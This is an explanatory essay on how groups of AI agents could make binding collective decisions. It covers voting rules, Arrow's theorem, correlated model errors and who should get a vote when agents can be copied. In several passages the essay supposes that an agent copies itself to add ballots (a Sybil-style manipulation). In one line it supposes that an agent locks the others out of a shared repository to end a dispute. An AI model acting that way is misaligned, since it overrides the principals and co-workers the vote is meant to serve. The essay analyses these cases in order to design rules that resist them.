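# How a Group of AI Agents Could Take a Binding Collective Decision

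## What a group must do to have taken a decision

A collective decision is a choice that a group makes as a group and that applies to all its members, including those who wanted something else. Social choice theory is the study of how groups make such choices. List (2013), in *Social choice theory*, describes it as a cluster of models and results about turning individual inputs, such as votes, into collective outputs. Computer scientists study how separate machines come to hold the same value, and political philosophers study why the losers of a vote should go along with it. All three fields bear on what it takes for a group of AI agents to decide something together. An agent is anything that has preferences or goals and can act on them, which here mostly means a running instance of an AI model. Its principal is the person or body on whose behalf it acts.

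Take nine agents that have to write one program together and must choose its programming language: Rust (R), Go (G) or TypeScript (T). They rank the three like this:

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
| 3 | TypeScript | Go | Rust |
| 2 | Go | TypeScript | Rust |

A profile is the complete list of voters' rankings. An aggregation rule is a fixed method that turns any profile into a group ranking or a group choice. Many such rules exist, and four familiar ones are enough to create a problem here.

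Plurality counts first choices and nothing else. Rust has four, TypeScript three and Go two, so Rust wins.

A runoff keeps the two leading options and drops the rest. Go goes out, both of its supporters prefer TypeScript to Rust, and TypeScript wins 5–4. (Ranked-choice voting, which drops the weakest option round by round, comes to the same thing when there are only three options.)

Head-to-head voting compares the options two at a time. Go beats Rust 5–4 and TypeScript 6–3. An option that beats every other option is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the 18th century that such an option should win.

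The Borda count, proposed by Condorcet's opponent Jean-Charles de Borda, gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each last. Go wins again, with 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 points. Rust gets 8, all from its four supporters, and TypeScript also gets 8.

So each of the three languages wins under some reasonable voting rule, even though the agents' rankings stay the same. The oddest result is Rust's win under plurality voting, because five of the nine agents rank it last and it loses to each of the others head to head. Borda criticized plurality voting for this defect in 1784, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

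The profile is artificial, and voting methods usually disagree less in real elections. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) notes that ranked-choice and runoff winners rarely differ in practice, but it also cites the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, where plurality, ranked-choice voting and the Borda count would each have elected a different mayor. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* gives a constructed example with 55 voters in which five methods produce five different winners.

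No single voting rule is agreed to be the correct one. Go looks like the sensible compromise for the nine agents, and both Condorcet's and Borda's rules would have chosen it, but the two rules can disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a 21-voter example in which one candidate wins every head-to-head contest and another has the highest Borda score, and it reports that which of them should win is still disputed. Arrow's theorem, which the encyclopedia's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out, shows that no rule can meet all of a short list of attractive conditions.

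The nine rankings determine the group's choice of language only when combined with a rule. The agents have to fix the rule before anyone sees the rankings, because an agent that picks the rule after seeing them is in effect picking the language.

### Four tests of a decision

Suppose the nine agents did agree on a runoff in advance, and TypeScript has won. Asking whether they have decided could mean asking whether the procedure gives one outcome, whether every agent has recorded the same one, whether it would survive a second vote, or whether the four Rust agents treat it as binding. Some of these can be true without the others, so it helps to have a separate word for each property.

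A decision is *unambiguous* when the procedure gives one outcome and every agent holds the same record of it. The runoff gives one outcome here, though narrowly. If one of the two Go agents had been offline, the last round would have ended 4–4, and the group would have needed a tie-break that it may never have agreed on. Even when the count gives a clear result, agents can hold different records of it. Suppose the final result reaches six agents, but the other three have seen only the first-round tally, with Rust in front. Those three start writing Rust while the other six act on the final result.

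A decision is *stable* when a new vote, a new voting order or a small change in membership would not reverse it while preferences stay the same. TypeScript is far from stable, because any agent could propose replacing it with Go and six of the nine would vote in favour. Go is much more stable, since no majority prefers anything else to it. But it beats Rust only 5–4, and two more agents with the Rust ranking would make it lose 6–5. A few votes can matter in much larger electorates too. In the 2022 Oakland election, 29 first-choice votes separated the second and third candidates, and a few write-in ballots were enough to make the runoff winner differ from the ranked-choice winner.

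How often a group has an option like Go, which beats all its rivals, depends heavily on the kind of group. *BallotRank* (2026) counts such an option, called a Condorcet winner, in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. The share falls to about 74% in 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. Nine agents choosing a programming language probably resemble an online poll more than a city election, so their procedure should cover the case where no option beats all the others.

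A procedure is *authoritative* when its result is itself a reason to comply, whatever the result is. If Go wins and the four Rust agents write Go, that is weak evidence of authority, because Go was their second choice and they may simply find it good enough. It would be stronger evidence if TypeScript won and they wrote TypeScript, because they ranked it last.

Authority of this kind is necessary in what the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls the "circumstances of politics", which Latham-Gambi (2020) explains in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics* as a felt need for a common decision together with disagreement about what it should be. Nine agents with one program to write can't just agree to disagree, as they could about a theory. On Latham-Gambi's account, the losers keep their opinion but abide by the common standard for as long as it is in force. For example, a Rust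 agent can write good TypeScript while still believing that Rust was the better choice.

People can accept an authority as binding and still disagree about what it requires. Latham-Gambi's example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case in which a New York court had to decide whether a man who had murdered his grandfather could inherit under the grandfather's will. The judges all thought it would be unjust for him to inherit, and they all accepted that the law bound them, but they disagreed about what the law required. Similarly, the members of a group of agents could all be willing to follow the group's decision but disagree about what that decision was.

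Finally, a question is *closed* when the parties have stopped contesting it and act on one answer. Closure depends on what the agents do, so it can happen without any authority. For example, one agent might end the argument by locking the other eight out of the code repository. A result can also have authority without closing the question, as when agents respect every result but keep calling new votes.

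### Deciding, coinciding and obeying

Nine agents could all write Go without having decided anything as a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells an example from John Searle in which people scattered about a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. A dance troupe could make the same movements as a performance, but only the dancers would be doing something together. Searle attributes the difference to their intentions. Each person escaping the rain intends "I am running to the shelter", while each dancer's intention to run there depends on a further intention about what *we* are doing.

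Agents that run on the same model can make matching choices without any agreement, to a degree that people would not. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an early run of a game-building exercise in which 30 such agents came online at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared code repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The paper treats this as conformity, because agents differ only in context, model and scaffolding (the software around the model), and when these match, their choices tend to match. The 18 agents had not agreed on the name, so if one had renamed its branch a minute later, the others would have had no grounds to complain.

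Margaret Gilbert's account of acting together centers on the right to complain. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack speeds ahead, Sue is entitled to rebuke him, but she could not rebuke a stranger who happened to be going the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert traces this entitlement to a *joint commitment*, which begins only when everyone has openly expressed readiness and ends only when everyone agrees to end it. Many philosophers find the ban on leaving without the others' agreement too strong and would accept a commitment from which a member may withdraw. If the nine agents had only this weaker commitment, a Rust agent that lost the vote might be free to quit the project.

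A willingness to cooperate is also not enough. In Michael Bratman's example, two people each intend that they paint the house together, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple all over. They do not share an intention to paint it until their plans fit together. Nine agents that agree only on having *some* common language are in about the same position.

Another puzzle is how one member can intend what the whole group will do when that member cannot decide it alone. David Velleman's solution is that each member intends to act on the condition that the others intend the same. Critics reply that if every intention depends on the others, holding back is as reasonable as going ahead, and it is unclear whether the members have settled anything. A voting procedure avoids this problem in practice because the agents commit beforehand to act on the count, which can take place without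 anyone forming a further intention.

A tally alone is therefore not a decision. "The group prefers Go" might be a summary of nine rankings, a view that all nine agents hold, or a position that belongs to the group itself. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* calls these aggregate, common and corporate attitudes, and warns that mixing them up causes confusion. In the nine-agent example, the Borda count is the summary. Only two agents ranked Go first, and whether the group has taken Go as its position depends on what the agents had agreed to do with the count.

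A command raises a different difficulty, because it can produce clear and repeatable results without the group having decided anything. Formally, a dictatorship is a voting method that takes any profile of ballots and returns whatever one named voter ranks first. It never produces a tie, and a second vote under the same rule returns the same winner. A separate requirement, anonymity, excludes dictatorship, because it allows the outcome to depend on how many voters cast each ballot but not on who they were. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, draws a similar line between two people singing a duet and an orchestra with a conductor.

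Most very large teams of AI agents are like the orchestra, or more so. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent was the lead and 999 were helpers. The experimenters told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead. This clearly worked well, and a team with a single goal may have little to vote on. If the agents had elected their lead, one could say that its orders rested on a collective decision, but the experimenters assigned the roles.

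### Why AI agents raise the question afresh

Committees and parliaments have long faced these problems, but they could take some things for granted that a group of AI agents cannot. One is the list of voters. An operator can start another copy of an agent whenever there is computing power to run it, and two extra copies of an agent that prefers Rust would overturn Go's head-to-head win. Another is that each voter brings their own judgement. If all nine agents run on the same model with similar instructions, a 9–0 vote may carry little more information than a single agent's opinion.

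Agents also increasingly act for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies settings in which each agent serves its own user, with no built-in shared goal, but all draw on one resource, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. An agent that gives way gives up something that belongs to its user, who may never have agreed to be outvoted. The thousand-agent team had no such conflict because all its members were working on the same proof.

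Products that put agents in this position already exist. Paliskara and colleagues mention a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add to one group cart, and an OpenAI product that gives each person an agent in a space shared with teammates. Each agent serves a user, and the researchers write that it is unclear how the agents should act for the group as a whole.

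## Deciding who has a vote when agents can be copied

A vote cannot begin without a list of voters. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) calls the question of whose views count *standing*, and argues that designers have to answer it at the start because even a vote on who may vote needs voters. For AI agents, the answer also has to work when voters can be copied.

Suppose that one of the three TypeScript agents starts copies of itself, and that each copy casts the same ballot.

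| Extra copies | First choices (Rust–TypeScript–Go) | TypeScript against Go | Borda points (TypeScript–Go) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4–3–2 | 3–6 | 8–11 |
| 2 | 4–5–2 | 5–6 | 12–13 |
| 4 | 4–7–2 | 7–6 | 16–15 |

Two copies are enough for TypeScript to beat Rust in the plurality vote. It needs four to beat Go under head-to-head voting and the Borda count. With four copies, TypeScript has seven of the 13 first choices and wins whichever of the four rules described so far the group uses. The Rust agents could respond with copies of their own, and the choice of language would then depend on who had the largest computing budget.

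### What counts as one voter

The running instance is the obvious candidate for a voter, because it formed the ranking and will have to write the code. But an operator can multiply instances, and it isn't always clear where one ends and another begins. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or the same person running twice. The same puzzle arises in more mundane cases, such as when an agent restarts from a saved state or sends out four helpers to read documentation.

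If each model had one vote, shared by all its instances, copying an instance would gain no extra votes. However, instances of one model may serve users who want opposite things, and if all nine agents ran on the same model, there would be only one voter. Models can multiply too, though more slowly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of different models on multiple-choice questions. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of them probably built on the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87%, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. It is hard to say whether a pair like that should have one vote or two.

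The principal is a better candidate for the vote when agents work for different people, because the principals bear the loss if their agents lose, and starting another agent doesn't create another principal. Suppose one company runs the four Rust agents, a second runs the three TypeScript agents and a third runs the two Go agents, with one vote per company. Go then beats each rival 2–1, however many copies anyone makes. However, a company with one agent has as much say as a company whose thousand agents do nearly all the work. A company can also gain votes by registering subsidiaries. If a single company runs all nine agents, it could choose the language itself.

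Each developer could have one vote. Developers are few and easy to identify, and they shape how their models behave. But a developer has no obvious stake in whether someone else's program is written in Go or Rust, and two customers of the same developer would not have separate votes.

All four answers can leave out people whom the decision affects. In Baum's example, a self-driving car learns how fast to drive only from its occupants, so the other people affected by its pollution have no say. The future users of the nine agents' program are in a similar position.

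When agents represent people with different wishes, as in the choice of a programming language, the best default seems to be to give the vote to the principal and treat its instances as delegates. If the group is instead trying to establish a fact, how much a vote adds to what the group knows matters more than whose interests it represents.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss copying at the scale of a whole society, in which digital minds might have moral status and a claim to political rights. If these minds could vote under ordinary democratic principles, those that reproduce fastest would gain control. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop elections from being decided by who could afford the most "voting-clones". For example, anyone who made a copy might have to share their voting power with it. Shulman and Bostrom don't conclude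 that digital minds should have no vote.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any given cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the production of such minds. They tentatively add that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if these had the same moral status as other minds, to remove the incentive to make them.

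### What a voting rule can do by itself

If nobody can tell copies from other voters, one might hope for a voting rule that makes copying useless. A rule is *false-name-proof* if no agent ever gains by voting under several identities. Majority rule is not. In an example from Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, one agent prefers A and two prefer B, so the first adds two false identities and wins 3–2. (Security researchers call this kind of trick a Sybil attack. It also threatens the protocols by which machines keep a common record despite Byzantine agents, which may behave arbitrarily.)

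A sensible rule should also satisfy *participation*, meaning that no agent gains by staying away. Almost no rules satisfy both participation and false-name-proofness. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) gives a short proof of the central step, which is that adding a copy of an existing ballot never changes the outcome under such a rule. False-name-proofness means that the agent that made the copy cannot prefer the new outcome, and participation means that the copy cannot prefer the old one. Both have the same ranking, with no ties, so the outcome must be the same.

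The number of identical ballots therefore never matters, so a vote of 100 to 1 must be decided the same way as a vote of 1 to 1. If the rule treats the two options alike, both votes must be decided by a coin flip.

*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) covers rules that may use chance and extra ballots that may differ from the original. It shows that if a rule treats all options alike and no voter can gain by abstaining or casting extra ballots, the rule must work as follows. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and elects the one every voter prefers, or flips a coin between them if the voters disagree. The nine agents disagree about every pair of languages, so each language would win with probability one third, just as it would if nobody voted.

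Counting each distinct ranking only once stops identical copies from adding votes, but an agent can still gain influence by starting a copy that votes differently. The nine agents have three rankings between them, and among these Go beats each rival 2–1. If a TypeScript agent started a copy that voted TypeScript, Rust, Go, this fourth ranking would reduce Go to a 2–2 tie with both rivals. Under the ordinary count, it would take three copies to bring TypeScript level with Go.

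### Identity checks, costs and fixed weights

Conitzer's result applies when the voting rule depends only on the ballots and extra ballots cost nothing. The practical remedies each remove one of these conditions.

Identity checks use information from outside the ballots. Conitzer and Yokoo review several and find them all either easy to get around or unpopular. Social security numbers would identify people, but most users refuse to provide them. CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles that are easy for humans and hard for programs, don't stop a person from opening a few extra accounts by hand, and they are useless when the legitimate voters are programs. Another method uses the network of who knows whom. A cheat's false accounts can link to one another freely but reach everyone else only through the cheat, so organisers can exclude accounts that are linked to trusted ones only through a small number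 of others. This also excludes honest newcomers, including newly started agents, which have no connections yet.

*Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer) describes a scheme in which organisers check the identities behind only enough votes to remove the incentive to cheat. In a majority vote between two options, they check one more of the winner's votes than the loser has in total. If Go leads TypeScript 6–3, for example, they check four of Go's votes. Suppose one TypeScript voter uses four copies of itself to cast extra votes, so that TypeScript leads 7–6. The organisers then check all seven TypeScript votes. The agent behind five of them can identify itself only once, so the organisers remove four votes. Go leads 6–3 again, and they start a new check on Go's votes.

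An identity check fails if an agent can borrow or steal someone else's credentials. AI agents add a more basic problem, because an instance's only credentials come from its operator, who can issue any number of them. A check on agents is therefore useful only if it identifies the principal each agent acts for.

The other solution is to charge for extra votes. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) studies a choice between two options in which winning is worth 1 to each voter, the first vote is free and every further vote costs *c*. The best false-name-proof rule always elects a unanimous choice. Otherwise, the leading option wins with probability ½ + *c* × (its lead in votes), up to 1. An extra vote then raises a voter's chance of winning by at most *c*, so the expected gain never exceeds the vote's cost.

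With *c* = 0.15, Go's 6–3 lead gives it a 95% chance of winning. Adding four copies of an agent that prefers TypeScript would raise TypeScript's chance from 5% to 65%, but that gain of 0.60 equals the cost of the copies (4 × 0.15), so the agent has no net gain from copying itself. As the electorate grows, close results become rare, and the probability that this rule picks the true majority's choice approaches 1.

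Problems arise when agents share the cost. All three TypeScript agents would get the gain of 0.60, and splitting the cost would reduce it to 0.20 each. Wagman and Conitzer also find the best rule that resists such coalitions, but it performs much worse. With *c* = 0.1 and each option preferred by at least a third of voters, it picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in very large electorates. The cost also has to be significant relative to the stakes. Running one more agent for a minute may cost almost nothing, while the choice of language could matter a great deal to its principal.

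A group can avoid pricing altogether by fixing voting weights in advance. It registers its voters on some date, gives each a weight, and makes any later copies share the original's weight, much as Shulman and Bostrom suggest. A TypeScript agent and its four copies would then each cast a ballot worth a fifth of a vote, and the plurality count would stay at 4–3–2. But the group needs a reliable record of who copied whom, and an operator that expects a vote can start its extra agents before the registration date. Fixed weights also become outdated as members join and leave. They probably work best for small groups with known principals, though those groups need them least.

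### How much a copied vote tells the group

Now suppose the nine agents are voting on a factual question with two possible answers, such as whether a proposed fix will stop a crash. Votes from copies look like more evidence than they are, even when the copies are honest.

The case for voting on facts rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. If each voter is right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gives the formula, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways in which a majority can be right. For nine voters with *p* = 0.6, it is

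P = Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(9−*k*), summed over *k* = 5 to 9,

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. The result is about 73%. Nine identical agents are right only 60% of the time, because when one is wrong they all are.

Most groups fall somewhere in between. Let *r* be the correlation between any two voters' errors, from 0 for independent voters to 1 for identical ones. With *n* independent voters, the number of correct votes has variance *np*(1−*p*). Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n*−1)*r*, because each voter now tends to err together with the *n*−1 others. As *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sets out, the group then behaves roughly like a smaller group of independent voters, whose number is

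*n* / (1 + (*n*−1)*r*).

Nine voters with a correlation of *r* = 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones. Adding more voters hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is two here. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-member committee with a correlation of only 0.1, which is worth about ten independent voters.

The formula is a rough guide. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews results showing that groups with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies, depending on how the errors cluster.

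Using different models helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, making the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The models' majority answer matched that of 100 human annotators 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% expected from independent voters and 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time. The annotators were often divided, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, but the effective number of votes was also about two when the task was to compare pairs of answers.

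Other measurements point the same way:

- Across 71 models on one leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give a third. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so stronger models may not solve the problem.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often buried it.
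- In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three model calls that produced trading signals had a correlation of 0.96 and were worth 1.03 votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about what one call would manage alone.

Voting can still help a little. The three classifiers in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* were each right between 84.7% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

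Agents' tastes can be correlated, as well as their errors. In Anthropic's August 2026 report, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch the same name, although they could have chosen almost any name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Anthropic expects less uniformity in ordinary use, where agents have different backgrounds and run on different models. These shared tastes are separate from any conformity that develops once agents see each other's votes.

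Shared tastes among agents matter even if each principal has exactly one vote. If the four agents that chose Rust run on the same model and none of their users mentioned a language, their votes may reflect the model's tendency to favour Rust rather than any user's wishes. An organiser could test for this by asking a fresh instance of the model, one not acting for any user, to rank the three languages.

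## Choosing a rule for combining rankings

Once the nine agents have settled who votes, they need a rule that turns their rankings into one choice. Head-to-head voting did well in the first example, where Go beat both its rivals. Suppose, though, that the agents had these rankings instead:

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
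| 3 | Go | TypeScript | Rust |
| 2 | TypeScript | Rust | Go |

Rust beats Go 6–3, Go beats TypeScript 7–2, and TypeScript beats Rust 5–4. This is a *majority cycle*, a pattern that Condorcet discovered in 1785. It arises even though every agent's own ranking is consistent. Whichever language the group adopts, a majority would prefer one of the others. If the agents kept voting on whether to replace the current language, they could move from Rust to TypeScript to Go and back to Rust without any agent changing its ranking.

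Some rules still give an answer. Plurality elects Rust, and so does a runoff, in which Rust beats Go 6–3 after TypeScript drops out. The Borda count ends in a tie between Rust and Go, with 10 points each. But five of the nine agents prefer TypeScript to Rust, and they could fairly ask why the group should follow a rule that overrides them. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can avoid all such drawbacks, if the list of drawbacks is even moderately long.

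### Arrow's theorem

Earlier writers had compared particular voting rules. Arrow, who was still a graduate student, instead listed properties that a rule ought to have and asked which rules have all of them. The modern version of his list, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, has five conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible profile, including profiles in which voters rank some options as equal.
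- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every voter strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others want.

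Arrow's theorem states that if there are at least three options and finitely many voters, no rule meets all five conditions.

A rule can easily meet four of the conditions. Head-to-head majority voting fails only social ordering, because majority preferences can form cycles. The Borda count fails only independence, and a rule that always copies one agent's ranking fails only non-dictatorship.

### How the proof works

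In the proof, a set of agents is called *decisive* if, for every pair of options, the group ranking puts one above the other whenever all members of the set do, however the other agents rank them. Weak Pareto makes the full set of nine agents decisive. The proof shows that every decisive set of two or more agents contains a smaller decisive set, so some single agent must be decisive.

The first step is to show that if a set of agents gets its way on one pair of options when all the other agents disagree, it also does so on every other pair. Suppose the four agents in the top row prefer Rust to TypeScript, the other five prefer TypeScript to Rust, and the rule ranks Rust higher. By independence, the rule must rank Rust higher whenever the agents divide this way over the two languages, wherever they place Go.

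In another profile, the four agents rank Rust first, TypeScript second and Go last, while the other five put TypeScript first and rank Rust and Go in either order. The rule puts Rust above TypeScript, as before, and TypeScript above Go, because all nine agents do. Since the result has to be a ranking, Rust must come above Go. This holds however the five rank Rust and Go, so by independence the rule puts Rust above Go whenever the four agents do. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs, so the four agents are decisive.

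The second step is to split a decisive set in two. Suppose that the seven agents in the top two rows of the table are decisive. All seven prefer Go to TypeScript, so the rule must put Go above TypeScript. There are then two possibilities for Rust:

- The rule puts Rust above TypeScript. Only the four agents in the top row want this, so they have won a contest against everyone else and are decisive.
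- The rule puts TypeScript level with Rust or higher. Since Go is above TypeScript, Go must also be above Rust. Only the three agents in the second row want this, so they are decisive.

Any decisive set with two or more members splits in the same way. One part gets the first ranking in the table, the other part gets the second, and everyone outside the set gets the third. If we start with all nine agents, we need at most eight splits to reach an agent that is decisive alone. That agent is a dictator, so no rule can meet all five conditions.

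The splitting has to end because the number of agents is finite. Peter Fishburn found in 1970 that with infinitely many voters, some rules meet all five conditions. But Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed two years later that such a rule has decisive sets that make up less than a millionth of the population, or less than any smaller fraction. They called this an "invisible dictator". An operator can make many copies of an agent but not infinitely many, so the original theorem applies to any real group.

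### What the theorem leaves open

If a problem has a right answer, the best rule is the one that finds it most often, and Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent one rule from being better at this than all the others. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, treats the answers that language models give to a problem as their preferences and concludes that there is no optimal process for deciding between them, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem.

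The theorem also leaves group choice possible. The nine agents need only one language for one program, and on the first profile, head-to-head voting even gives them a full ranking, with Go first, TypeScript second and Rust third. But they can't have a guarantee, before they see the ballots, that a rule will meet Arrow's other four conditions on every profile. The political scientist William Riker concluded that democracy is incoherent if it means government by the will of the people. Others reply that it was never reasonable to demand all five conditions at once.

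Some rules are also better than others. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) compares several rules on other standard criteria. Plurality can elect the option that does worst head to head, as with Rust in the first profile. The Borda count can reject an option that more than half of the voters rank first. Under ranked-choice voting, an option can lose because some voters ranked it higher.

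A rule called *ranked pairs* has none of these three faults. It goes through the head-to-head results from the most lopsided to the closest and skips any result that would complete a cycle. On the second profile, it accepts Go over TypeScript (7–2) and Rust over Go (6–3), then skips TypeScript over Rust (5–4). Rust wins, and the group overrules the smallest of the three majorities. By the theorem, ranked pairs must still violate at least one condition, and it violates independence.

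### Ways out and what they cost

A rule only has to handle the profiles that might come up, and sometimes voters' rankings have a pattern that rules out cycles. A profile is *single-peaked*, for example, if the options fit on a line where each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The first profile fits the line Rust–Go–TypeScript, which might order the languages by how closely they work with the hardware.

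Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with single-peaked rankings and an odd number of voters, head-to-head majorities always form a ranking. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, the middle voter when they line up by favourite. In the first profile, the line has four agents who favour Rust, then two who favour Go, then three who favour TypeScript, so the fifth of the nine favours Go. Go beats Rust because the median voter and everyone on the TypeScript side prefer it, and it beats TypeScript because the median voter and everyone on the Rust side prefer it. Each group is a majority because it includes the median voter as well as everyone on one side.

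The second profile doesn't fit any line. On a line of three options, nobody ranks the middle one last, but each language is some agent's last choice here. The two agents that rank TypeScript first complete the cycle by preferring Rust to Go. If they preferred Go to Rust, Go would beat both other languages.

With an even number of voters, ties can prevent majority results from forming a ranking, even when the profile is single-peaked. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks three options C, A, B and the other ranks them B, C, A. A ties with B, and B ties with C, yet both voters prefer C to A. Hervé Moulin's solution is to add a "phantom" voter, a fixed ballot that fits the same line and makes the total odd.

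The group can't ensure that its members' rankings are single-peaked. It could reject ballots that don't fit the pattern, but then the two agents that rank TypeScript first, Rust second and Go third couldn't say what they want. Discussion may help, since some evidence suggests that deliberation brings people's rankings closer to the pattern. A group can also check whether its ballots fit. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) does this for AI benchmarks, with the metrics as voters and the AI models as options. When the metrics' rankings are single-peaked, or meet one of two similar restrictions, majority rule satisfies the rest of Arrow's conditions. The nine agents could run the same kind of check, but they would still need a rule for sets of rankings that fail it.

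Most of the familiar voting rules violate independence instead. Under the Borda count, Rust and Go tie on the second profile. Suppose one of the agents that rank Go first moves Rust from last place to second. Every agent still ranks Rust and Go in the same order as before, but Rust now wins with 11 points to Go's 10.

Philosophers disagree about how bad this is. Gerry Mackie argues that independence excludes information that is relevant in the ordinary sense. In the 2000 US presidential election, for example, it would require the group's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, a third candidate. But rules that violate independence tend to reward voters for misreporting their rankings. Ranked pairs limits the harm because it departs from the head-to-head results only when those results conflict with each other.

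A third possibility is to stop requiring a consistent ranking. James Buchanan objected to Arrow that a group isn't a person and need not have rational preferences. Arrow answered that without consistent preferences, a group's choice can depend on how the group reaches it, such as the order of votes. A weaker condition, that only strict preferences be consistent, is enough to prevent this. It allows A to tie with B and B with C while A beats C. Amartya Sen showed that some rules meet this condition together with Arrow's other four.

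Allan Gibbard then showed that all such rules are oligarchies. The group prefers one option to another whenever every oligarch does, and it never goes against any oligarch's strict preference. A single oligarch is a dictator. If all nine agents are oligarchs, each has a veto, and since they disagree about every pair of languages in both profiles, each profile produces a three-way tie.

Finally, the group can let chance decide. A *maximal lottery* gives each option a probability, chosen so that no option beats the lottery on average. On the second profile it picks Rust with probability 5/9, TypeScript with 3/9 and Go with 1/9. To check this, compare the lottery with simply choosing Rust. TypeScript beats Rust by one vote and comes up three times in nine. Go loses to Rust by three votes and comes up once in nine. The average margin is therefore

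(3/9 × 1) − (1/9 × 3) = 0,

and the margins against Go and TypeScript also average out to zero. A theorem of John von Neumann's from game theory guarantees that every profile has such a lottery. If one option beats all the others, as Go does in the first profile, the lottery picks it with certainty. Picking one agent at random and adopting its favourite would give Go only two chances in nine there.

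A lottery treats the agents fairly before the draw, but it doesn't remove the cycle. Whichever language is drawn, a majority would prefer a specific alternative and might want to draw again. The agents also need a source of randomness that none of them controls.

| Rule | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Rust | Rust |
| Runoff | TypeScript | Rust |
| Borda count | Go | Rust and Go tie |
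| Head-to-head majorities alone | Go | No winner |
| Ranked pairs | Go | Rust |
| Veto for every agent | Three-way tie | Three-way tie |
| Maximal lottery | Go | Rust 5/9, TypeScript 3/9, Go 1/9 |

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) made a similar comparison on real data, ranking competing AI agents by several methods, including a version of maximal lotteries and ranked pairs. The middle of the ranking changed with the method, while the top and bottom stayed about the same.

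For the nine agents, ranked pairs looks like a good default. It elects the option that beats every other head-to-head when there is one, it resolves cycles by dropping the weakest majority, and any agent can repeat the count and get the same result. The group still has to agree on a tie-break beforehand. Ballots that carry more than a ranking, such as grades or utilities, offer a different way around Arrow's theorem.

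### Would AI agents run into cycles?

The choice of cycle-breaking rule matters more the more often cycles occur. In the usual starting model, each voter's ranking is random, with all rankings equally likely. *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates* (Kim and Shin, 2026) uses a formula for the probability that one option beats all the others.

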